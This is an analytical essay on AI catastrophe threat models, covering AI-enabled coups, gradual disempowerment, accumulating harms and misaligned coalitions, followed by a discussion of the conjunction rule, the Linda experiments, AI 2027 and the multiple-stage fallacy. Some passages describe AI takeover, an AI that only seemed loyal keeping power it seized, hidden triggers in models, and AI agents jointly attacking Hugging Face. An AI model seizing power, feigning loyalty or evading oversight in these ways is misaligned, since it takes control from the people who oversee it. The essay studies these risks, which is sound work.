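A coup needs far fewer willing people than a biological attack, and they face fewer technical obstacles because they already have legitimate access. A company can train its model to refuse a terrorist, but its leaders may be able to order a version that doesn't refuse them. Stopping a coup therefore depends on whether employees, auditors, courts, soldiers or rival companies notice it and can still intervene.

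No AI-enabled coup has taken place, so the evidence is indirect. Centuries of history support the claim that rulers depend on cooperation, and few people would dispute that some leaders would seize power if they could. People can disagree much more about whether a group could gain a large enough lead over its rivals, and keep it secret long enough, to make resistance hopeless.

The third premise is also in tension with Carlsmith's argument about AI takeover. A human group can rely on AI systems to take power only if the systems do what their operators want, and in that case one of the argument's main premises is false. Better methods for controlling AI could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making a coup easier. But a coup attempt could also lead to an AI takeover, because whoever attempts it has to trust AI with weapons and institutions, and may remove the people who could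 have stopped the AI from acting for itself. An AI that only seemed loyal might then keep the power it had taken on the group's behalf.

A coup in one country would be terrible, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers came to dominate the rest of the world or at least deprived it of a decent future. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. AI makes such permanence more plausible than it used to be because, if the second premise is true, AI removes one of the main ways dictatorships end. Whether permanent rule by a few people would destroy most of humanity's potential also depends on what those people want.

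### Gradual disempowerment

Nobody has to plan a coup for people to lose power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary competition could produce the same result through steady improvements in AI, without a sudden jump in its abilities or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take control. Their six core claims need these premises:

1. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for human labour and thinking in almost every role.
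2. Competition leads companies, governments and individuals to replace people with it.
3. The economy, the state and culture serve people largely because they need people, so they serve them less as that need disappears.
4. The failures reinforce one another.
5. People don't correct the process in time.
6. Humans as a whole permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens.

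The third premise is central to the argument. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has usually earned wages too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and the share of national income paid for labour has stayed close to 60% for over a century. States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or represented.

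Earlier machines did not break this connection. The calculator took over arithmetic, but someone still had to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be able to do both. AI could also remove a limit on how badly a society can treat its people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments and ideologies have done dreadful things to people, but a society that failed to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapsed because it could not run without them.

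Competition and political influence would make the change hard to resist. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence both the state and public opinion. They could then use the resulting policies to earn more money.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in a growing economy. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because markets stop supplying what they need. The relative version is easier to believe,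 but it also requires the value judgement that a comfortable humanity with no control over its future has lost most of its potential.

Other versions skip the milder outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a short path from widespread use of AI to people losing paid work and then being unable to afford to survive. An obvious remedy on this path is to give people money from another source.

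Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* bases the main criticism of gradual disempowerment on that remedy. He agrees that human wages may vanish but doubts that human income will. If AI systems earn no wages, the proceeds of their work go to their owners. If they earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. People with money will also keep choosing which films, news and companions to pay for, which limits how far culture can shift against their interests.

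Davidson finds it even harder to see how the most powerful people would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If AI is aligned, they will have truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them of a coming disaster, and they are few enough to make a deal. He concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

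Kulveit replied in a comment on Davidson's post that the argument doesn't need misaligned AI, if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He argues that owning shares protects people only while the state enforces their property rights, and that the state is one of the institutions that may stop serving them. Someone later added on his behalf that a person who can still work can survive losing their savings, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

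Kulveit also distinguishes formal power from real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends them. Similarly, AI systems that serve a government might be loyal to the institution, while the president or minister nominally in charge merely approves the systems' decisions. Another commenter objected that British kings lost their power in something more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift, since Parliament's supporters beheaded one king and drove out another.

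Another reply in the paper's defense is that powerful people might go along with their own disempowerment. Some could accept a bargain to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let AI take over their domain. Once enough of their competitors had accepted, the rest would find it hard to refuse. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to share the gains.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the threat himself, with about 20 competing AI companies, several rival blocs, and people who increasingly prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, at least when the AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He still thought it unlikely to go that far, partly because millions of AI researchers, working for years, could probably finish solving alignment while the process was under way.

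Davidson's objection is strong against the sixth premise, but it doesn't undermine most of the others. He accepts that AI could deprive most people of their economic value and that states might then neglect them. The argument for gradual disempowerment is therefore more credible if it concludes only that most people lose power. That is a route to oligarchy, which may or may not be an existential catastrophe.

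The fifth premise also needs more support than Kulveit and colleagues give it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the harm but omit feedback that would slow it, and show societies moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and workers might similarly organise against AI long before it replaces them.

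This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why companies might defeat it. But they show only that correction could fail, not that it probably would. Jedlička doesn't predict a peaceful correction. He expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict, which might reverse the process or lead to a worse outcome.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* notes that the argument also assumes today's institutions serve people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If they already serve people badly, a smaller further decline would disempower people, but AI would be responsible for less of the total decline.

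### Accumulating harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route, though it ends in a collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis says that an abrupt, large-scale event caused by extremely capable AI destroys humanity or its prospects. The accumulative hypothesis says that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The second needs these premises:

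1. AI causes many serious but limited harms.
2. The harms aggravate one another.
3. They weaken society faster than people can repair it.
4. A shock arrives while society is fragile.
5. Failures spread from one system to another until society collapses.
6. The collapse is irreversible.

Jedlička lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario as manipulation, threats to security, surveillance that erodes trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. For instance, deepfakes might make people distrust the news at the same time as unemployment makes them angry with the government. A cyberattack or financial crisis that the country would once have survived could then bring down its institutions.

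Fragility greatly increases the risk of collapse because small shocks are far more common than large ones. Suppose a healthy society would collapse only under a shock that comes once a century on average, while a weakened one would collapse under a shock that comes once a decade. If we treat these as yearly chances of 1% and 10%, the chance of at least one such shock in 30 years is about 26% for the healthy society (1 − 0.99³⁰) and about 96% for the weakened one (1 − 0.90³⁰). So if the third premise is true, the fourth is likely to become true given enough time.

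The first premise is also secure, with more direct evidence than the first premise of any other threat model here. Grey and Segerie report that the AI Incident Database has recorded more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes, biased lending decisions and leaks of personal data.

There is much less evidence for the third premise. A record of a thousand incidents doesn't show that their effects are accumulating, because people often respond to a harm by repairing the system that caused it. Jedlička's objection about missing feedback therefore applies here too. Kasirzadeh describes critical thresholds beyond which society becomes fragile, but leaves it to other work to determine their values. Without those values, it is hard to say what would count as evidence that we are or aren't approaching a threshold.

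As with a biological attack, the final premise of irreversible collapse is demanding because societies have recovered from plagues, wars and the fall of empires. Something would have to keep people from rebuilding this time, and we can't learn what that would be from a long list of present-day harms.

Different evidence would count against accumulating harms and gradual disempowerment, though some writers group them together. In Kulveit and colleagues' relative version of gradual disempowerment, the economy grows and institutions run smoothly, but not for people's benefit. Proof that society was becoming more resilient would therefore count against Kasirzadeh's threat of accumulating harms, but might not count against theirs at all. Bales's polycrisis is closer to Kasirzadeh's account because it also relies on harms that make one another worse.

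### Who is in charge?

All these lists assume that we can distinguish misuse, in which people direct AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which AI does harm that nobody asked for. Ngo proposes dropping the distinction. As AI systems become agents, a person who misuses one will mostly give it a task to carry out by itself, and what it does next may look the same as if it had started on its own.

The technical defences overlap, too. Developers can use many of the same tools to watch for AI systems that misbehave and for users who make dangerous requests. Detecting whether an AI is waiting for a chance to change its behaviour is similar to detecting a hidden trigger that a person has planted in a model. And an AI that sends another AI a message that makes it misbehave poses much the same problem as a person who words a request to get past a model's safeguards.

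Ngo instead proposes the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. Such a group could be a terrorist cell, a corporation that breaks the law or part of a government, and either its humans or its AI systems could be giving the orders. An earlier post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticized a similar division because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone else for a large personal benefit. If a company rushes out a dangerous system, for example, any resulting harm is neither an unforeseeable accident nor the company's goal.

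Ngo's proposal uses a logically weaker premise, since "some coalition seizes power" is true whether humans or AI systems lead it. If people agree that the total risk is 10%, they can support better monitoring without settling how much of it comes from each kind of coalition. His category leaves out gradual disempowerment and accumulating harms, which can happen without anyone trying to seize power.

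The distinction is still essential for some decisions. Suppose a new training method makes AI much more obedient. This should reduce the risk from AI systems that pursue their own objectives, but it would also help a general who wanted to stage a coup. Anyone deciding whether to publish the method would need to know which risk was larger.

### The premises side by side

The table compares these threat models with Carlsmith's account of an AI takeover. "Yes" means the threat model needs the premise in its usual form.

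| Premise | AI takeover | Biological or cyber attack | Coup | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulating harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared by two or more threats** | | | | | |
| AI outperforms the best humans at important work | Yes | No, uplift is enough | Yes | Yes, at almost all work | No |
| People intend to do harm or seize power | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI does what those people want | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
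| AI replaces the people whom rulers or institutions depend on | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safeguards or attempts at correction fail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Peculiar to one threat** | | | | | |
| AI seeks power that its designers never intended | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Attackers overcome physical or other practical obstacles | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A few people gain control of the decisive AI | No | No | Yes | No | No |
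| Institutions stop serving people they no longer need | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harms make society so fragile that a shock destroys it | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Needed only for an existential catastrophe** | | | | | |
| Even the most powerful humans lose control | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| The loss is permanent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The future under the new rulers or systems is far worse than the one humanity lost | Yes | No, extinction or collapse is enough | Yes | Yes | No, collapse is enough |

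The only premises that appear in every column are that safeguards or correction fail and that the loss is permanent. These premises may be more likely to hold for some threats than for others. Defenders might have days to contain an epidemic but decades to notice that citizens were losing their influence. People have also survived many epidemics, but nobody has yet had to remove a government that didn't need human soldiers.

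The threats can therefore rank differently for existential catastrophe than for serious harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophic biological attack, and a 1% chance that such an attack would leave humanity unable to recover. The existential risk from an attack is then 0.1%. Suppose there is also a 4% chance that most people gradually lose their influence, and a 25% chance that this loss would spread to everyone, become permanent and ruin the future. The existential risk from gradual disempowerment is then 1%, ten times as high, even though the biological attack is more than twice as likely to cause serious harm.

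## Does a longer list of premises make a threat less likely?

A catastrophic biological attack must be at least as probable as a catastrophic biological attack from which humanity never recovers. The second event requires everything the first does, and one thing more. This is an instance of the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

P(A and B) can't be greater than P(A). When A is true, B is either true or false, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and the last term can't be negative.

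Adding a premise to a threat model never makes the threat more probable, and it makes the threat less probable unless the new premise is certain to hold given the others. The size of the drop depends on how likely the new premise is given the others. A premise with a 99% chance of holding removes a hundredth of the threat's probability, while one with a 10% chance removes nine tenths.

However, the rule ranks two threats only when they are nested, meaning one has all the premises of the other plus more. In Carlsmith's argument, for example, the first four premises describe AI systems that do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, which has a probability of about 14% on his 2021 figures. Adding permanent disempowerment lowers the probability to 5.4%, and adding the premise that this would be an existential catastrophe lowers it to 5.1%. An AI takeover and a coup each need a premise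 that the other lacks, so the rule can't rank them.

When two threats aren't nested, the one with more premises can easily be more probable. Suppose one threat has two premises, each with a 30% chance of holding given those before it. Its probability is 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%. Another has five premises at 90% each, so its probability is 0.90⁵, or about 59%. The second threat would need 23 such premises to become less probable than the first.

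### Linda and the invasion of Poland

People often break the conjunction rule even where it applies. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked students to read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

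Among students with no background in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. In a group of Stanford doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability, statistics and decision theory, 85% did the same.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the rule. They showed 142 undergraduates only the two critical statements, and 85% still chose the feminist bank teller. They reworded the first statement to plainly include bank tellers whether or not they are feminists, and 57% of a new group still rated that statement less probable. When asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% of people chose the feminist bank teller. Most participants obeyed the rule only in a group of graduate students with statistical training who rated both statements on a nine-point scale, and 36% of that group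 still broke it.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well a statement fits the description and report that judgment as a probability. Linda sounds like a feminist and doesn't sound like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the fit. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

Another of their experiments is closer to forecasting AI risks. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension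 alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the event that required more was rated more than three times as likely.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. But people usually see forecasts this way, without a less detailed version for comparison.

The invasion made the story more convincing because it supplied a cause. Someone who is asked about a diplomatic break with no context has to think of a reason for it, and may not find a good one. Once the question mentions an invasion, a break seems a natural response. Suppose a forecaster gives the invasion a 1% chance, and a break in relations a 30% chance if the invasion happens. The chance of both is 0.3%, because the invasion has to happen too. But the forecaster thinks of the 30%, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this pulls the estimate upwards.

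### The dispute over wording

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that most supposed errors of this kind don't violate probability theory, which distinguishes the chance of a single event from how often something happens in a group. He proposed that many of them would disappear if researchers asked about frequencies instead.

The word "probability" causes part of the trouble, because in ordinary speech it can also mean plausibility or credibility. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain the word to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Only seven of their 39 explanations were mathematical. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that a nonmathematical reading is sensible, because an experimenter who describes Linda at length presumably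 wants people to use the description.

They then described 200 women who resembled Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of the 20 people in one study broke the rule, and three of 23 did in another. When they asked instead for the probability that a randomly chosen one of the 200 women was a bank teller, and the probability that she was a feminist bank teller, 16 of 24 people broke it.

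Tversky and Kahneman had already noticed in 1983 that people make fewer errors when asked about frequencies. In a question about men over 55 who have had heart attacks, errors fell from 65% to 25% when they asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead of "what percentage". They thought this worked because it made people notice that one group lies inside the other. Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that frequency judgments are open to large biases too. If one group of people estimates the number of bank tellers and a separate group estimates the number of feminist bank tellers, the second estimate is still higher. Gigerenzer answered in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) that he had never claimed frequencies make every such error disappear, and that he had tested models of when they do.

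Ralph Hertwig then pointed out that "and" is ambiguous as well. If we invite "friends and colleagues" to a party, we don't mean only the colleagues who are friends. He and Kahneman designed experiments together, with a third psychologist as arbiter. The results, reported in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), supported some of each side's predictions but did not end the disagreement. When people judged a single category, the error appeared with "bank tellers and feminists" but not with the clearer "bank tellers who are feminists". When they also judged an unrelated category, such as high school teachers, it appeared with the clearer wording too.

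A much larger replication supports Kahneman on Linda. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, recruited 1,032 people and showed each of them one version of the question. On average, they estimated that out of 100 women like Linda, 10 were bank tellers, 19 were "bank tellers and feminists", and 20 were "bank tellers and are feminists". The last phrase is less ambiguous, but using it made no difference. The error did not appear in a similar story about a rebellious man named James, where people expected 18 Republicans in 100 and 15 Republican artists.

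The error is real, but it depends on the story and on how the researcher asks. Gigerenzer's objection is strongest against the original Linda problem, where "probable" could easily mean "plausible". It is harder to apply to the forecasters in Istanbul, who made forecasts as part of their jobs and chose from a scale of percentages. The experiments also suggest that people comparing nested AI threats could guard against the error by putting the threats side by side and asking in how many of 100 imagined futures each one happens.

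### Detailed stories about AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. It has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which it slows down. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the scenario reminded him of the Linda problem. He said people love vivid scenarios but are bad at judging probabilities from them, and he thought the future was vastly more likely to differ from the one described.

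He must be right about the story as a whole, as he would be about any story with so much detail. If a scenario contains 50 details, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the others before it, the chance that all are true is about 0.5%. But we can infer very little from this about the scenario's main forecast. Superintelligence could arrive in 2027 even if most of the surrounding events never happened. Someone who dismisses the forecast because the story is improbable also misuses the conjunction rule, since A can be very likely even when "A and B" is not.

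*AI 2027* describes its scenario as "one of many possible futures", and according to a later note, 2027 was the single year its authors considered most likely when they published it. The most likely outcome can still be improbable. For example, seven is the most likely total of two dice, but it comes up only one time in six.

*AI 2027* also gives reasons for including so much detail. It compares the exercise to the American military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan. Working through a whole sequence makes people notice questions they had missed, and concrete predictions let others check years later who was right. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, hoped that readers would find the story wrong and write their own. Lunt quotes him on this in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and then does this. Tversky and Kahneman would accept much of this reasoning, since they thought scenarios useful for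 stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

When the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2027*, it said it hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". This is a weaker claim than that the story will come true, and so more probable, because many different futures could resemble the story. It is also harder to test unless someone says in advance what would count as a resemblance.

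Stories in which things go well deserve the same caution. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people find it easier to believe that a plan will succeed through a series of likely steps than that it will fail in one of many individually unlikely ways. A company's detailed plan for keeping its AI under control could therefore seem safer than it is. The years ahead will certainly contain surprises, but adding any particular surprise to either kind of story for realism makes that story less probable.

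### How many premises does an argument have?

To compare a threat that has two premises with one that has five, we have to know how many premises each has, and logic doesn't give us a number. We can turn two premises into one by joining them with "and". We can also turn one into two, by a trick that works for any claim whatever. Take the premise that a burglar will try the house this year. It is logically equivalent to this pair:

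- A burglar will try the house this year, or it will snow on Christmas Day.
- A burglar will try the house this year, or it won't snow on Christmas Day.

Both claims can be true only if a burglar tries the house. If the chance of an attempt is 10%, the chance of snow is 50%, and the two are independent, the first claim has a probability of 55% and the second has a probability of about 18% given the first. Multiplying these gives the original 10%.

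Nobody would argue about burglars in this way, but sensible people also divide the same argument differently. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces his six premises to three:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 (65%).
2. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (35%).
3. Deployed systems that seek power in this way will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

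The product is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the longer version. He dropped the premise about strong incentives to build the systems and merged the last three premises into one. He also lowered the probability of the premise about alignment from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy.

Before rounding, these figures slightly break the conjunction rule. The six premises together imply the three, so the three-premise version must be at least as probable, but its product is smaller. The gap is trivial compared with his own range of 1% to 40%. Still, if a careful author trying to be consistent can't quite give matching probabilities to two versions of his own argument, small differences between estimates for different people's arguments mean very little.

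A natural unit of assumption would solve the counting problem. Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein hoped that philosophers could break every meaningful statement down into the simplest possible statements, but Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* gives no example of one. Counting sentences doesn't work either, because a single sentence can contain any number of claims.

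Unlike the number of premises, an argument's total bits of surprise stay the same when we split or merge premises. In information theory, a claim with probability P has −log₂ P bits of surprise, so a premise with a 50% chance has one bit and a premise with a 25% chance has two. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so we can add up the bits along a chain of premises. The two premises at 30% total 3.5 bits, whereas the five at 90% total only 0.8. Carlsmith's argument has 4.3 bits in its long version and 4.5 in its short one. But we need the probabilities to calculate the bits, and once we have them we can multiply them directly instead of counting anything.

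The number of premises in an argument is a matter of convenience. Carlsmith says that his premises divide his main uncertainties into "chunks" that feel roughly right to him. Someone who is sure that companies want to build the AI systems he describes would merge the first two of his six premises, while an engineer might divide the third into ten. These divisions are useful when they show where two people disagree, but they make it pointless to compare the number of premises in different arguments. Writing out the threat of a biological attack in twenty premises instead of four would not make the attack less likely.

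### When does Ockham's razor apply?

Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't make more assumptions than we need, seems to be another reason to favour threats with short lists of premises. Sober argues that the razor is justified in some kinds of case, for reasons that differ between them.

He distinguishes a razor of silence from a razor of denial. Suppose we have no evidence about whether an AI takeover would involve a war between countries. Under the razor of silence, we leave the war out of our threat model. The conjunction rule supports this, because a takeover is at least as probable as a takeover with a war. Under the razor of denial, we assert that there will be no war. That adds a premise, and a takeover without a war can't be more probable than a takeover. Similarly, someone who argues that AI takeover is the only serious risk from AI, because one risk is simpler than five,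 is making a claim about the other four and needs evidence for it.

Simplicity can be evidence for a theory when there is something to explain. When two students hand in identical essays, the match is far more probable if both copied from one source than if each wrote the same words independently. Likewise, when some 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it was sensible to look for a shared cause before considering 700 separate faults, and the agents had in fact been exchanging messages. But the catastrophe in a threat model hasn't happened yet, so there is no match that a theory with fewer causes could explain better.

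Sober's other main example is fitting curves to data. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every data point, but it then follows the random errors in the measurements as well as the real pattern, so it often predicts new points badly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to correct for this. In a common form of his criterion, a model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives the data, which measures fit, minus the number of its adjustable parameters. An extra parameter therefore raises the score only if it increases that logarithm by more than one.

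Akaike's result is the nearest thing to a proof that fewer assumptions are better, but it doesn't carry over to lists of premises. A premise such as "there will be strong incentives to build APS systems" isn't a parameter fitted to a record of past catastrophes, and no such record exists. The result would apply to a forecast of how fast AI abilities will grow, where there are data and several possible curves. Using it there may give a better estimate for Carlsmith's first premise, but that improvement doesn't depend on how many other premises follow.

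### Must a good argument be short?

Some people who discuss AI risk think a strong argument should fit into a sentence or two, because each further step is another chance to be wrong. Others reply that an argument's length mostly reflects what the audience already accepts. A researcher who works on AI safety may agree at once that capable planners with faulty objectives would tend to seek power. A newcomer will need to hear what it means for an AI to have an objective, and why money or computing power would help with almost any objective. The argument takes longer to explain to the newcomer, but it depends on the same premises.

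Those who reply in this way are right that a longer text does not make a threat less likely. Definitions and examples lengthen an argument without adding anything that must be true for the conclusion to follow. A second reason to believe a premise also lengthens the argument, but it makes the conclusion more probable. Carlsmith spends more than forty pages on his six premises before he gives them probabilities, and cutting those pages would not make an AI takeover more likely.

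But those who ask for short arguments are right that every necessary premise counts, including the unstated ones. A premise doesn't become more probable because everyone in a group believes it. If the group shares a mistaken assumption, arguments that rest on it will look short to its members, and outsiders who ask for the missing steps may seem slow to understand.

Short arguments of this kind are common on both sides of the AI debate. "We can always switch it off" is only six words, but it assumes that people would notice the problem in time, that those in charge would agree to act, and that the AI couldn't prevent them. "Nobody knows how to give AI human values, so it will kill us" assumes that the AI will have goals of its own, that those goals will conflict with our survival, and that it will be powerful enough to get its way. To compare the two fairly, we would have to write out both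 sets of premises and estimate the probability of each premise, given the ones before it.

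## Does breaking a risk into stages make it look too small?

The chain rule is exact, but multiplying the probabilities of a list of premises can still give a badly wrong answer. Many people who discuss AI risk think the answer is usually too low, and their standard example is a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination: the early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the gathering of delegates, and the party convention. According to an excerpt in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage. Since 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%, he put Trump's chance of the nomination at 2%.

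By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance, but betting markets gave him 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate the general mistake of splitting an event into stages, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a number that is far too small.

Trump won the nomination. This doesn't prove that Silver was wrong, because events with a 2% probability should happen one time in fifty. But *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes Silver's own view that 2% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. A modest change at each stage would have been enough to get there, since six stages at 70% give about 12%.

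According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver thought his main mistake was relying on educated guesses instead of building a statistical model. Sam Wang (2016) agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, and added that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time. A forecaster who set that data aside would probably have given Trump a low probability even without using stages. The case is therefore weaker evidence against multiplying than its fame suggests.

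### How the product comes out too low

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. Suppose all the jelly beans in a jar are the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance of drawing ten blue beans in a row is one in three, because once the first bean is blue the others must be too. Someone who multiplied together a 1/3 chance for each of the ten beans would get about one in 59,000.

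This mistake is easier to make about the future than about a jar. To estimate the last two stages correctly, Silver had to suppose that Trump had already won early states and outlasted most of his rivals. Such a candidate would be much stronger than the one Silver knew in August 2015. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who understand conditional probability revise their views too little when they only imagine being surprised. The market's 74% required roughly a 90% chance of gathering enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. Those estimates would have sounded wildly overconfident the previous summer.

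People also forget that multiplying the stages' probabilities leaves out any other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky doesn't think this omission mattered much in Silver's case. It matters more for AI, though Carlsmith expected the routes outside his six premises to add little.

Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities. If you never give a stage more than 80%, you can't give a ten-stage event more than 11%, however likely it is. Warnings about overconfidence can make this worse. A sceptic who wants a low answer can also keep adding stages.

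Even giving each stage 95% can make a risk look too small. Suppose the right probability of some event is 90%, and someone divides it into 24 stages. If they give each stage 95%, they will feel confident at every step, but 0.95²⁴ is only 29%. To get back to 90%, they would have to give each stage an average of 99.6%. Few people would go that high unless they noticed that the stages mostly happen or fail to happen together, and that 24 stages were a poor way to divide the event.

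### Jeff Kaufman's reply

The worst example Yudkowsky gave was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people's bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made his probabilities conditional. For instance, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business given that society hadn't collapsed. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none that seemed at all likely.

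Kaufman conceded more on the other points. It is hard to imagine that several surprising things have happened and then think as if you had seen them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave a good example using Kaufman's figures, which implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case the technology for revival would also be more likely to arrive. Kaufman also admitted that his first version had too many categories for "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later corrected this. But he denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough.

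Kaufman thinks breaking an estimate into stages is useful in general. Businesses predict sales by estimating how many people will see an advertisement, how many of those will visit the website, and how many visitors will pay. He says this works much better than guessing the final number directly. This is a fair defence of multiplying stages together, but a business can measure each rate on thousands of customers, while nobody can measure how often power-seeking AI that has done a trillion dollars of damage goes on to disempower humanity.

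Others objected to the word "fallacy". Once a method is called a fallacy, critics can dismiss an estimate just because it uses stages, without finding anything wrong with the probabilities. Yudkowsky identifies particular mistakes in Silver's forecast, but he mostly asserts that Kaufman's estimate contains mistakes without identifying them.

### How much do the stages depend on one another?

The size of the error from poor conditioning depends on how strongly the stages are related. Suppose a forecaster thinks two views of AI are equally likely. On the hopeful view, each of five stages on the way to a catastrophe has a 20% chance, and on the grim view, each has a 90% chance. If asked about any one stage by itself, she will say 55%. Multiplying her five answers gives 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

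The right answer is the average of what the two views imply for the whole chain:

½ × 0.2⁵ + ½ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 30%

She can get the same answer by multiplying the five conditional probabilities, but they have to be 55%, 77%, 87%, 89% and 90%. They rise because each stage that occurs makes the grim view more credible.

Some people think this is the main reason staged estimates of AI risk are too low. People usually make these estimates in response to someone who is predicting a disaster. If the first three stages happen as that person expected and you didn't, you have reason to trust them more about the fourth, even if you still don't understand their reasoning. Carlsmith's reviewers show a hint of this pattern, since those who gave one of his premises a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too.

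There is also a theorem that points this way. It concerns logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that gradually learn which mathematical statements are true. If a simple procedure produces a series of statements ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, then

Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ | ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

Assuming that every statement the procedure has produced so far is true, the reasoner becomes almost certain that the next one is true too, even if the statements have no logical connection. But the theorem describes the limit of a very long series, and AI threat models have perhaps six stages. The theorem gives no reason to assign the sixth stage a probability of 95% rather than 40%.

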